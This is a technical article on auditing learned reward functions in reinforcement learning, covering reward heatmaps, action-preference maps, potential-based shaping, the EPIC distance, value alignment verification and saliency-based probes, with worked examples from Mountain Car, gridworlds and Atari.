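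An auditor can miss the effect of throttle in the same way. In OpenAI's continuous version of the task, where the car can push with any force up to a limit, *MountainCarContinuous v0* (2016) gives the reward as 100 for reaching the target minus a penalty based on the squared actions. If the car is coasting, even a full heatmap over position and velocity would be blank except at the goal. The penalty for building momentum appears only when the auditor also varies the throttle.

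### Ng and Russell's recovered rewards

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) contains one of the earliest plots of a recovered reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed optimal behavior. The answer is never unique. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the candidates, such as a large gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one. Their plots show one reward that fits the behavior, which may not be the one the expert was following.

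For Mountain Car, Ng and Russell built the reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped curves spaced evenly along the track. They divided position and velocity into a 120-by-120 grid and used 5,000 states in the optimization, according to the replication notes *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*. The fitted reward depended only on position, so a single curve showed all of it.

The vertical axis of that curve runs only from about −2.5067 to −2.5063. Small wiggles fill the plot because it is scaled to fit them, but the reward is practically a constant −2.5 per step. This matches the true reward, which is also constant until the car arrives. The wiggles can't affect the best policy much, because they add up to at most 0.08 over 200 steps, while arriving one step sooner raises the total reward by about 2.5. An auditor who ignored the scale might worry about a bias too small to justify even one extra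 step.

In a harder test, Ng and Russell moved the true reward to a stretch around the valley floor, so that the best policy was to park there. The recovered curve was correctly high around the valley floor, but it also had an artifact toward the right-hand end. They attributed the artifact to states from which the car cannot avoid running off that side. When no action can change the outcome, the expert's choices contain no information about the reward, so the values plotted for those states mean little.

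Both curves show the fitted rewards completely, but only because Ng and Russell restricted the rewards to functions of position. If the demonstrator had disliked moving left at speed, this method could not have represented that preference, and nothing in the curve would have shown that it was missing.

### The CLIP reward landscapes

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) plots a reward computed with CLIP. CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to turn a picture and its caption into similar vectors. The reward is how closely the vector for a rendered image of the current state matches the vector for a sentence describing the goal. For Mountain Car, the sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag."

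Much of an image has nothing to do with the goal, so they also tried a correction called goal-baseline regularization. It uses a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, here "a car in the mountain." Let s, g and b be the vectors for the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0 this is the plain similarity between image and goal. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal counts. Values in between remove part of the supposedly irrelevant information.

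In CartPole, where a cart has to balance an upright pole, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the reward against the pole's angle. In Mountain Car, they plotted it against the car's position, once with the standard line-drawing graphics and once with realistic textures on the car and mountain. They then trained agents on the rewards.

| Environment | Reward curve | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Highest with the pole upright; α has little effect | 100% success for most values of α |
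| Mountain Car, standard graphics | Highest roughly at the flag, but poorly shaped | No successful agent |
| Mountain Car, textured | Highest at the flag; well shaped with regularization | 100% success for most values of α |

The plots matched the training results in all three environments. They also suggested that the standard version failed because its graphics look too little like the photographs CLIP was trained on. More realistic textures later helped a simulated humanoid learn to kneel as well, raising its success rate from 36 to 91 percent.

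A single image of the valley shows the car's position but not its velocity, so this reward can't contain a velocity bias. The Mountain Car curve over position therefore leaves out very little. The CartPole curve is less complete because the image also shows the cart's position on its track.

A curve like this can also be used to calculate whether reversing earns more total reward. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, a successful trip takes 100, and the car then stays at the flag. Rocamonde and colleagues did make the goal a state that the car cannot leave, and their discount factor of 0.9999 is too close to 1 to matter here. Success earns at least 100 times the lowest reward along the route plus 100 times the reward at the flag. A car that never reverses earns at most 200 times the highest reward it can reach that way. With invented values of 0.30 at the flag, 0.25 at the lowest point of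 the route and 0.27 at the best position reachable without reversing, success earns at least 55 and not reversing earns at most 54. An auditor could read the real values off the plot.

With strong regularization, the textured curve had the shape of the hill. It was lowest at the valley floor and rose on both sides, so a car gained reward by backing up the left slope. The failure with the standard graphics is harder to explain. That curve still peaked in roughly the right place, and Rocamonde and colleagues describe it as possibly difficult to learn from. It may well be that the best policy under that reward reached the flag and training failed to find it. The plot correctly predicted trouble, but it doesn't establish that the reward ruled out reversing.

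The curves also depend only on the state, so they would look the same whether or not the episode ended at the flag. CLIP similarities are generally positive, so if the episode ended on arrival, the car could earn more reward by staying away, as with the generous human trainers. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the usual endings because they reveal information about the task. In CartPole, dropping the pole normally ends the episode, so with that ending in place, any positive reward would have taught the agent to balance.

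### What a full grid costs

With k grid points for each of d input variables, the number of evaluations is

N = k^d

If the reward also depends on which of m discrete actions is taken, the count becomes m · k^d. If it depends on the next state as well, the count is m · k^(2d), although the physics of the task rules out nearly all pairs of state and next state. For Mountain Car with 100 points per variable, the three counts are 10,000, 30,000 and 300 million.

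BipedalWalker, the simulated two-legged robot that Tao and Cao used, has 24 state variables, including joint positions and speeds, ground contacts and ten distance readings. It also has four action variables, one for each hip and knee. Even at 10 points per variable, a full grid has far too many points to evaluate. The times below assume a million evaluations per second.

| Reward input | Points per variable | Evaluations | Time |
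|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, state | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| Mountain Car, state and 3 actions | 100 | 30,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| Walker, state | 10 | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years |
| Walker, state and action | 10 | 10²⁸ | 320 trillion years |
| Image, 84 × 84 × 4 | 2 | about 10⁸⁴⁹⁶ | – |

With 2 points per variable, covering the walker's states would take only 17 seconds, but the grid would contain just two settings of each joint. The last row is for a common input to agents that play Atari games, which consists of four grayscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. In the table, each pixel can only be black or white, and nearly all of the resulting images are visual noise that no game would display.

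Rocamonde and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the simulator's position variable, rather than pixels, and rendering an image at each value. This works whenever a few known variables generate the images, which is not true of images from a camera on a real street.

### Slices, projections and visited states

A slice fixes most of the variables and plots the rest. Tao and Cao did this for CartPole, which has four state variables. They fixed the cart's velocity and the speed of the pole's tip, then plotted the learned reward over cart position and pole angle. The result was close to a plane, which they compared to the task's true reward of 1 per step. A plane matches a constant reward only if it is level, and a single slice can't show how the reward changes with either speed. Covering ten values of each fixed variable would take 100 slices. The walker's 24 state variables form 276 pairs,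 and plotting any one pair means fixing the other 22 variables.

Plotting a reward in slices can miss a necessary step that moves between them. Tao and Cao gave a real drone the task of flying from one spot on the floor to another about 1.2 meters away. They plotted the learned reward across the horizontal plane at three heights, and in each plot it rose gradually toward the target. But the drone first had to leave the floor, which took it away from the target's height. Whether the reward favors that step depends on how its values compare between heights, and an auditor can read this off the plots only if they share one color scale. The reward evidently allowed takeoff, because the trained drone landed on average within 3 centimeters of the target.

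A projection averages over the variables left out of the plot instead of fixing them. The average covers the whole range of those variables, but opposite effects cancel. If a reward adds a bonus for moving right and an equal penalty for moving left, the average over both directions shows neither. Plotting the lowest and highest reward at each position would show the spread, but not what causes it.

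The easiest workaround is to plot only states that some agent has visited. Mountain Car has infinitely many possible transitions, so Jenner and Gleave plotted learned rewards over time along five episodes of expert driving. The curves were noisy, even after Jenner and Gleave simplified the rewards in ways that keep the best policy the same. They concluded that the noise probably reflected real errors in the learned rewards. An expert's route includes the necessary reversal, so a penalty on it would be visible in this plot. But the plot has no failing trajectory for comparison, so it can't show whether failing would earn more reward.

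For images, auditors often check the reward against labels on stored frames. Rocamonde and colleagues labeled images of the humanoid as kneeling or not kneeling and compared the rewards for the two groups. Each larger CLIP model separated the groups more clearly, but only the largest of the four could train an agent to kneel. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP rewards on stored trajectories from a simulated house. They measured the share of rewards given when the goal had been achieved and the share of achieved goals that were rewarded. Larger models did better on both measures and also trained better agents.

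These checks can only cover recorded behavior. The kneeling images came from training runs with the largest model, which learned to kneel. If it hadn't, there would have been few or no kneeling images to score. In the corridor example with b = 0.3, a fully trained agent visits only cells 2 and 3. A plot of its visited states would leave out both the key and the goal, and every reward shown would look unremarkable. To see the problem, an auditor has to get the working route from another source, such as an expert's demonstration or a planning program, and score that too.

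## Mapping which action the reward prefers

An action-preference map shows, for each state, which action has the highest long-run value under the learned reward. An auditor can follow the marked actions from the start and see whether they complete the task. With only a plot of rewards, the auditor would have to add up the rewards along each route.

### Building the map

In a task with a fixed number of steps, a solver works backward from the end. Let Qₙ(s, a) be the best return obtainable by taking action a in state s with n steps left. If the action leads to state s′, then

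Qₙ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Qₙ₋₁(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and Q₀ is zero. If chance affects the next state, the solver averages the last term over the possible outcomes. If the task has no step limit, it repeats the update until the values stop changing.

The auditor marks the action with the highest value in each state. For Mountain Car, this produces a plot of position and velocity, with one color each for pushing left, coasting and pushing right. The auditor then looks for states where a successful plan needs a different action from the marked one.

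In the corridor described earlier, the agent starts in cell 2 and has six presses to fetch the key from cell 0 and reach the goal in cell 4. The table shows the map along the working plan for b = 0.3 and G = 1.

| Cell | Steps left | Has key | Value of left | Value of right | Marked action | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | no | 1.6 | 1.8 | right | left |
| 1 | 5 | no | 1.9 | 1.5 | left | left |
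| 0 | 4 | yes | 0.6 | 2.2 | right | right |
| 1 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 1.9 | right | right |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.0 | 1.6 | right | right |
| 3 | 1 | yes | −0.3 | 1.3 | right | right |

The reward prefers the wrong action only in the first row of the map. One cell farther left, with five steps remaining, fetching the key is worth 1.9 and pressing right is worth 1.5, so an agent placed there would complete the task. But an agent that follows the map from the start never reaches that state.

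Averaging agreement over all states would hide this problem. The agent can reach 24 combinations of cell, key and steps left. In 18 of them the goal is already out of reach, so neither press is a mistake. The marked action is correct in five of the other six. An auditor could therefore truthfully report 96 percent agreement with the designers' wishes (23 of 24 states), even though the policy that maximizes this reward never reaches the goal.

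The map's states also have to include everything the plan depends on. A map that showed only cells would have a single arrow at cell 2, but the agent needs to go left from there if it doesn't have the key and right if it does.

### Changes that leave the map alone

A learned reward can look badly biased and still give the right map. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions to a reward that are always harmless in this sense. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and add

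F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Every policy that was optimal before is optimal afterwards, and the reverse. This is potential-based shaping.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof. The optimal long-run value Q* satisfies the same kind of equation as the solver's update. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

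Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ · max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

where E averages over the possible next states. This is the equation for the long-run value under the new reward r + F, so the new value is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Within any one state, every action's value changes by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. The values of all other policies shift in the same way, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

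Ng and colleagues also showed that any other addition changes the best policy in some environment with some original reward, so no other form is safe without further knowledge of the task. Such an addition may still be harmless in a particular task. The corridor's bonus for pressing right isn't potential-based, because the agent receives it even when stuck at the door, but at b = 0.2 the best policy still fetches the key.

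Klassen illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step forward, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth gains 1 each time, the same kind of loop that generous human trainers created. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back also subtracts 3, so the loop loses 2. The problem occurred in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal without penalizing it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

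### Displacement and discounting

Penalizing steps back is not quite enough if the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the corridor's reward is c times the agent's displacement, plus G at the goal. Moving one cell right then gives a reward of c, moving one cell left gives −c, and pushing against the locked door gives 0.

Without discounting, the rewards for steps left and right cancel, so only the final position matters. The working plan ends two cells to the right of the start and earns 2c + G. No failing plan can end more than one cell to the right, so none earns more than c. The reward therefore prefers the working plan for any positive c.

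With discounting, the charges for going left come first, and the later steps that should cancel them count for less. At γ = 0.9, the working plan earns

−c − 0.9c + 0.81c + 0.729c + 0.6561c + 0.59049(c + G) ≈ 0.886c + 0.590G

The best failing plan moves right once and still earns c, so the reward excludes the trip to the key once c exceeds about 5.16G. At γ = 0.5, the working plan earns about −1.031c + 0.031G, and the threshold falls to about 0.0154G. An auditor who checked this reward without discounting would pass it for every value of c.

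Correct shaping multiplies the potential of the new state by γ. Let Φ be c times the cell number, and set it to zero when the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps and finds that all the intermediate potentials cancel:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start)

With a potential of zero at the end, every plan in the corridor loses the same 2c, so the working plan keeps its lead of γ⁵G however large c is. The table shows both rewards step by step for c = 10, G = 1 and γ = 0.9.

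| Step | Working plan, displacement | Working plan, shaped | Always right, displacement | Always right, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −11 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | 11 | −29 | 0 | −30 |
| Discounted return | 9.45 | −19.41 | 10.00 | −20.00 |

The displacement reward looks sensible at every step, but the best policy under it never opens the door. The shaped reward gives −29 for entering the goal, so a heatmap would show the goal as the worst place in the corridor. The best policy under this reward still enters the goal, because running out of time at the door carries a penalty of 30.

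Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode matters most when a task can end in several places. In an example by Grześ, one ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives 100 and has a potential of 10. If the shaping keeps these potentials, the first ending earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so an agent with a discount factor above about 0.1 chooses the wrong one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential also has to be zero when an episode runs out of time.

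Correct shaping can even penalize progress. Müller and Kudenko show that, with a positive potential, a step earns a negative shaping reward if it raises the potential by less than a fraction (1 − γ)/γ of its current value. At γ = 0.9 this fraction is about 11 percent. In a longer corridor, moving from cell 10 to cell 11 would therefore earn a small negative shaping reward, although it brings the agent closer to the goal. An auditor who saw this on a heatmap could easily mistake it for a bias against finishing.

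### A flawed potential in Mountain Car

In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) shaped the Mountain Car reward of −1 per step with a potential that rose as the car moved right, toward the goal. They call this potential "flawed by design" because the car first has to move away from the goal. For comparison, they also used potentials based on the car's height and on its squared speed.

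The learning data came from a car that pushed at random. Every five episodes, the researchers let each learner's current policy drive once, and they averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes. The speed potential did best. The position potential sped up learning considerably compared with no shaping, but the resulting policy kept going right at the start of each episode, and its performance leveled off at more steps than with the height potential.

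This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the best policy, not how quickly a learner finds it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial value estimates include the potential. The position potential is therefore equivalent to an initial estimate that states farther right are better, which experience gradually corrects. A hundred episodes were probably too few to correct it fully.

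If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, a map from an exact solver would show the car reversing under the position-shaped reward. An auditor who saw the trained car push right could then conclude that the problem lay in training, not the reward.

An agent can learn badly even with an ideal potential. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 gridworld. When the initial value estimates were all 1 or all −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Initial estimates of 0.01 gave fast and stable learning. The scale of the potential also matters. When Harutyunyan and colleagues multiplied the height potential by factors between 20 and 100, even small changes in scale had a dramatic effect on learning.

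### Comparing rewards without solving them

An auditor who can't solve for the best actions can still remove the effect of shaping and compare what is left. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this with a measure called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

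Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. Suppose R is shaped with a potential Φ. A higher Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels similarly, and the last term removes any constant. All rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standard form.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

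In a three-by-three gridworld, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward given only at the goal with a rescaled and shaped version of it. The two rewards looked quite different as heatmaps, but the EPIC distance between them was 0. Two other rewards had the same best action in every cell for an agent that never slips, yet their EPIC distance was 0.27. One of them contained a cliff, so if the agent sometimes slips, the best route under that reward avoids the edge. An action-preference map drawn for an agent that never slips would therefore miss a difference that EPIC detects.

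They also tested learned rewards in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from an agent moving at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. The last column shows the true return of policies trained on each reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return |
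|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with good performance whichever transitions were used to compute it. The last reward was designed to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, the mirage, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on it performed about as badly as the worst in the table. The random agent rarely reached the mirage and the expert almost never did, so on their transitions this reward had a smaller distance than any of the learned ones. Only the mixture included enough transitions near the mirage to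 reveal the flaw.

Even with good coverage, a distance doesn't show whether the reward excludes a strategy. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough distance limits how much true return the learned reward's best policy can lose, but a reward at a moderate distance may or may not exclude the strategy. Suppose an auditor of the original corridor collects equal numbers of left and right presses, with one press in twenty entering the goal, and takes the true reward to be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The distance from the true reward is 0.31 for b = 0.2 and 0.39 for b = 0.3. These distances differ by only 0.08, although the first reward leads the agent to the key and the second excludes fetching it.

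Another objection, from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that the standard form combines states at random and so evaluates the learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. More recent work, such as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), still builds on the principle that rewards differing only by shaping are equivalent.

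### Simplifying a reward before reading it

EPIC measures how far the learned reward is from another reward, but in most audits the true reward isn't available for comparison. Jenner and Gleave therefore look for the most readable version of the learned reward. They represent the potential Φ with a small neural network and optimize it to make the shaped reward as simple as possible, where simple means either sparse or smooth. A sparse reward is close to zero almost everywhere, so a reader can concentrate on the few exceptions. A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow its trend. The method only needs to evaluate the learned reward, so it works however the reward was built.

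Ideally, this search would reduce the shaped corridor reward in the earlier table to just the 1 at the goal. It could not do the same for the displacement reward at γ = 0.9, because that reward has a different best policy.

In a gridworld where the true reward was 1 in one corner, Jenner and Gleave shaped the reward with three different potentials, one of them random. Their search for a simpler version recovered something close to the original every time. Rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In Mountain Car, the same search recovered clean curves from simple shaped versions of the true reward, which supports their view that the noise left in the learned rewards was real error.

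A simplified reward has the same best policy as the original but may be easier or harder to train on. An auditor can use it to identify the best policy but not to predict what a given training run will produce, as with the position potential in Mountain Car.

### Asking about a few states

A full map gives the preferred action in every state, though only a few states may matter. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of questions needed to determine whether an agent shares a tester's values. The agent passes if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the tester's.

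The exact test assumes that the agent always acts optimally for its own reward, and that the agent's and tester's rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. In each state, the agent's weights must then make the tester's best action worth more than each worse one. Each of these comparisons is an inequality, and the tester can drop the many that follow from others.

The corridor has two features, the direction of a press and arrival at the goal, with weights b and G. Let the tester's reward be the harmless version with b = 0.2 and G = 1. Each of the 24 states gives one inequality, but only four are distinct. In the starting state the condition is G > 4b, and one cell to the left, with five steps remaining, it is G > 2b. Wherever the agent has the key and enough time left, it is G > −2b. In all other states it is b > 0. If b > 0 and G > 4b, the other two conditions also hold, so checking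 these two can replace the whole map. The reward with b = 0.3 and G = 1 fails G > 4b.

The inequalities compare the tester's best actions only with worse ones, so they don't cover ties between best actions. If the tester's reward were 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the tester would be indifferent in the 18 states from which the goal can't be reached, and the test result would depend on the agent's assumed behavior there. Under an assumption of random presses, the starting condition would become b + G > 0, and the reward with b = 0.3 would pass.

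Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can run the exact test by reading the agent's weights, by sampling its rewards or long-run values, or by asking which of two trajectories it prefers. In one gridworld, the reward is 50 for the goal, -1 for an ordinary square and -50 for water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any agent that meets the assumptions, one checking that it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares and the other that it prefers ordinary squares to water.

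Watching actions alone can't give this certainty. An agent that chooses at random between two actions has one chance in 2ⁿ of answering n questions correctly, so no finite test can rule it out. This is a reason to query the reward directly. An auditor can easily accept the assumption of optimal behavior, because the audit examines what the best policy under the reward does. The assumption of shared features is harder to meet. Brown and colleagues suggest that the features could come from a neural network whose last layer is a weighted sum.

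They also tested the approach in simulated driving, where the tester has no written reward and can only compare trajectories. With simulated human answers, the best tests classified every reward correctly, one with only six questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72 percent accuracy. Someone who can't state the true reward can therefore still build a test, but the guarantee no longer holds. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) doesn't assume a single true reward, and studies the related problem of whether a system will meet unseen requirements drawn from the same population as those used to train it. It leaves open whether that population reflects what people want.

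A simpler way to choose questions is to look for critical states, where the choice of action matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical when

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

for a chosen threshold t. They wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot, so they computed this from the robot's own learned values. In the corridor with b = 0.3, that would hide the fault. The gap is 0.1 in the starting state, 0.2 in the next state of the working plan, 0.3 in the 18 states where the goal is out of reach, and 0.8 once the agent has the key in time. The one state with a wrong action is the least critical of the 24. Under a true reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the starting state would be among the six most critical, with a gap of 0.5.

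Brown and colleagues tried critical states as a test, using the tester's reward to choose them. In random gridworlds, the test still took many more questions than the alternatives, and its threshold needed careful tuning. Many of the chosen states were critical for the same reason, so the extra questions added little.

People also notice wrong actions more readily than missing states. Huang and colleagues showed 72 participants a few critical states of a program playing Pong. Trust fell sharply when one of these states showed a wrong action, but barely changed compared with a correct set when an important state was missing. If the learned reward gives a necessary action little value, the state that calls for it would be missing in the same way.

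In a second study, 60 participants judged two simulated driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants who saw ten critical states from each policy chose to take control from the worse one more often than from the other (p = 0.001). Those who watched a minute of driving or saw random states did not make this distinction.

### What a map requires

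Drawing a map takes a solver, a model of the environment and a state that people can read. For Mountain Car, the solver takes seconds to compute 6 million values, using 100 grid points each for position and velocity, three actions and up to 200 remaining steps. But the car usually lands between grid points, so the solver has to interpolate, and small errors can change which action the map marks where two values are close. In the corridor with b = 0.3, a difference of only 0.2 determined the fatal choice.

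A walking robot with 24 state variables has too many states for a solver to cover with a grid. An auditor could train a neural network to estimate the values instead, but then it would again be unclear whether the reward or the training is at fault.

The solver also has to predict where each action leads. Two equations do this for Mountain Car, but nobody has an exact model of how other drivers will respond to a lane change. A map made with a poor model may show the best actions for conditions the system will never face. The main advantage of EPIC and reward simplification is that they need no such model, but they don't identify the best action.

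Finally, the auditor has to recognize the states. An entry such as "left in cell 2, without the key" is easy to check against a plan. If the state is a camera image, the arrows can't be drawn on a small set of axes. For a language model, the state includes all the text so far, so an auditor can't list the states, let alone solve for the best continuation of each.

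## Probing the reward with altered inputs and trajectories

An auditor who can't draw an action-preference map, for instance because the reward function scores images, can still alter the input and see how the score changes. A counterfactual probe is a pair of inputs that differ in one chosen feature. If their scores differ, the reward depends on that feature. It is harder to find out whether the feature also affects a policy trained on the reward, and most probes researchers have tried so far don't show this.

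### From a saliency map to a hand-made test

An image contains thousands of pixels, so the auditor first needs an idea of what to change. Michaud and colleagues get their ideas from saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. They then test these ideas on inputs they construct by hand.

Auditors use two kinds of saliency map. Gradient saliency is the derivative of the reward R(s, a, s′) with respect to each number in the input. If the derivative for some pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the reward by about 0.005. To make an occlusion map, the auditor blurs one small region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Blurring removes information about exactly where things are and, if the input contains several frames, about how they are moving.

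Gradients suit inputs in which a single number is meaningful, such as a gridworld image with one pixel per cell. In video games, an object covers a patch of pixels and no single pixel matters much, so occlusion is a better fit. Michaud and colleagues also tried several more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

Neither kind of map shows whether a feature changes the best policy. In the corridor example, if a left press is coded as −1 and a right press as +1, the derivative of the reward with respect to the press is b. The maps for b = 0.2 and b = 0.3 look similar, although only b = 0.3 rules out the trip to the key. Multiplying the whole reward by ten makes every derivative ten times larger but doesn't change the best policy.

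### A reward for hiding the goal

The method worked most clearly in the CoinFlipGoal gridworld, where the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues fitted a neural network to these true rewards, using transitions from an expert policy, so human misjudgment did not affect the results.

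The network received images of the state before each move, s, and after it, s′. The correct rule requires both, because an agent that reaches the goal hides it, and only s then shows where the goal was. But the gradients were far larger for s′ than for s. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. In this environment the goal disappears from view exactly when the agent reaches it, so a network can score every transition correctly by giving 0 if a goal is visible in s′ and 1 if none is.

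They tested the guess on transitions that CoinFlipGoal never produces.

| Altered transition | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | negative |

The scores with no goal and with two goals fit the guess. The negative score with many goals shows that the network wasn't making a simple yes-or-no check. Michaud and colleagues concluded that it penalized visible goals.

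They then used the same reward function in a new environment with goals in both corners. Its outputs there were badly wrong, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Yet in both environments, policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, so an auditor would have been wrong to reject it for its outputs alone. It probably still worked because an agent that reaches either goal covers it, and having one fewer goal in view still scores higher than anything else.

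The same fault could make an agent fail in another environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine, but did not build, an environment where reaching a certain object removes every goal. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the goal is 5 steps away, and the object is 8 steps away. Suppose also that the learned reward is exactly 1 whenever no goal is visible. An agent that goes to the object collects 13, because it receives 1 on every step from the eighth to the twentieth. If the episode ends at the goal, an agent that goes there collects only 1, so the learned reward rules out reaching the goal. If the episode continues and the agent can stay on the goal, it collects 16, and the fault does no harm. The hand-made inputs reveal the fault but not which of these cases applies.

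### The score on the screen

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues fitted networks to a reward that was 1 whenever the player scored a point. In Breakout, the occlusion map mostly highlighted the ball, which is sensible because the player scores by bouncing the ball into bricks. In Seaquest, the map most consistently highlighted the score display.

The difference comes from timing. The Seaquest display changes in the same frame the reward arrives, so a network can detect the reward from a change in those pixels without being able to read the digits. The Breakout display changes one step later, which is too late for the network to detect the reward this way.

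Michaud and colleagues checked this by removing the display. The Breakout reward's outputs stayed the same, while the Seaquest reward's became much noisier. They then trained policies for 10 million steps with and without the display. The table shows the true returns, and the last column gives the learned reward's result as a share of the true reward's.

| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Share |
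|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

An auditor relying on the saliency maps would have misjudged which reward was more useful. The Breakout reward depended on the right object, but its policies earned little more than a third of the available return. The Seaquest policy reached 58 percent even without the display, the feature its reward depended on most. That figure is high partly because removing the display also nearly halved the return of the comparison policy, trained on the true reward. With one figure per condition and no measure of spread, the smaller differences may be noise.

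Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods flag many differences that don't affect the policy, but they warn that the methods can also miss faults. A map could easily mislead an auditor about the spinning robot arm described earlier. When Tien and colleagues computed gradients for the arm's learned reward, the bonus for joint speed showed up only as a slight positive gradient. They found the problem by also plotting the range of each input under the trained policy, where the speeds varied enormously. An auditor working before training doesn't have those ranges and would have to use the arm's physical limits.

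### Why saliency needs a second stage

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argued in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. They studied game-playing agents, not reward functions. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with further evidence.

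Saliency maps of Breakout agents highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which led to the popular claim that the agents aim the ball at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks and the tunnel sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, which one would not expect if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the score display, much as in Seaquest. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, including freezing it and replacing it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees but hardly changed the maps.

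Atrey and colleagues made these changes in the game's internal state and let the game draw the new image. The game would never display a blurred patch, by contrast, so a network's output for an image containing one may mean little. The same objection applies to the hand-made gridworld transitions. The two-goal environment partly addresses it, because a second goal was an ordinary part of that game.

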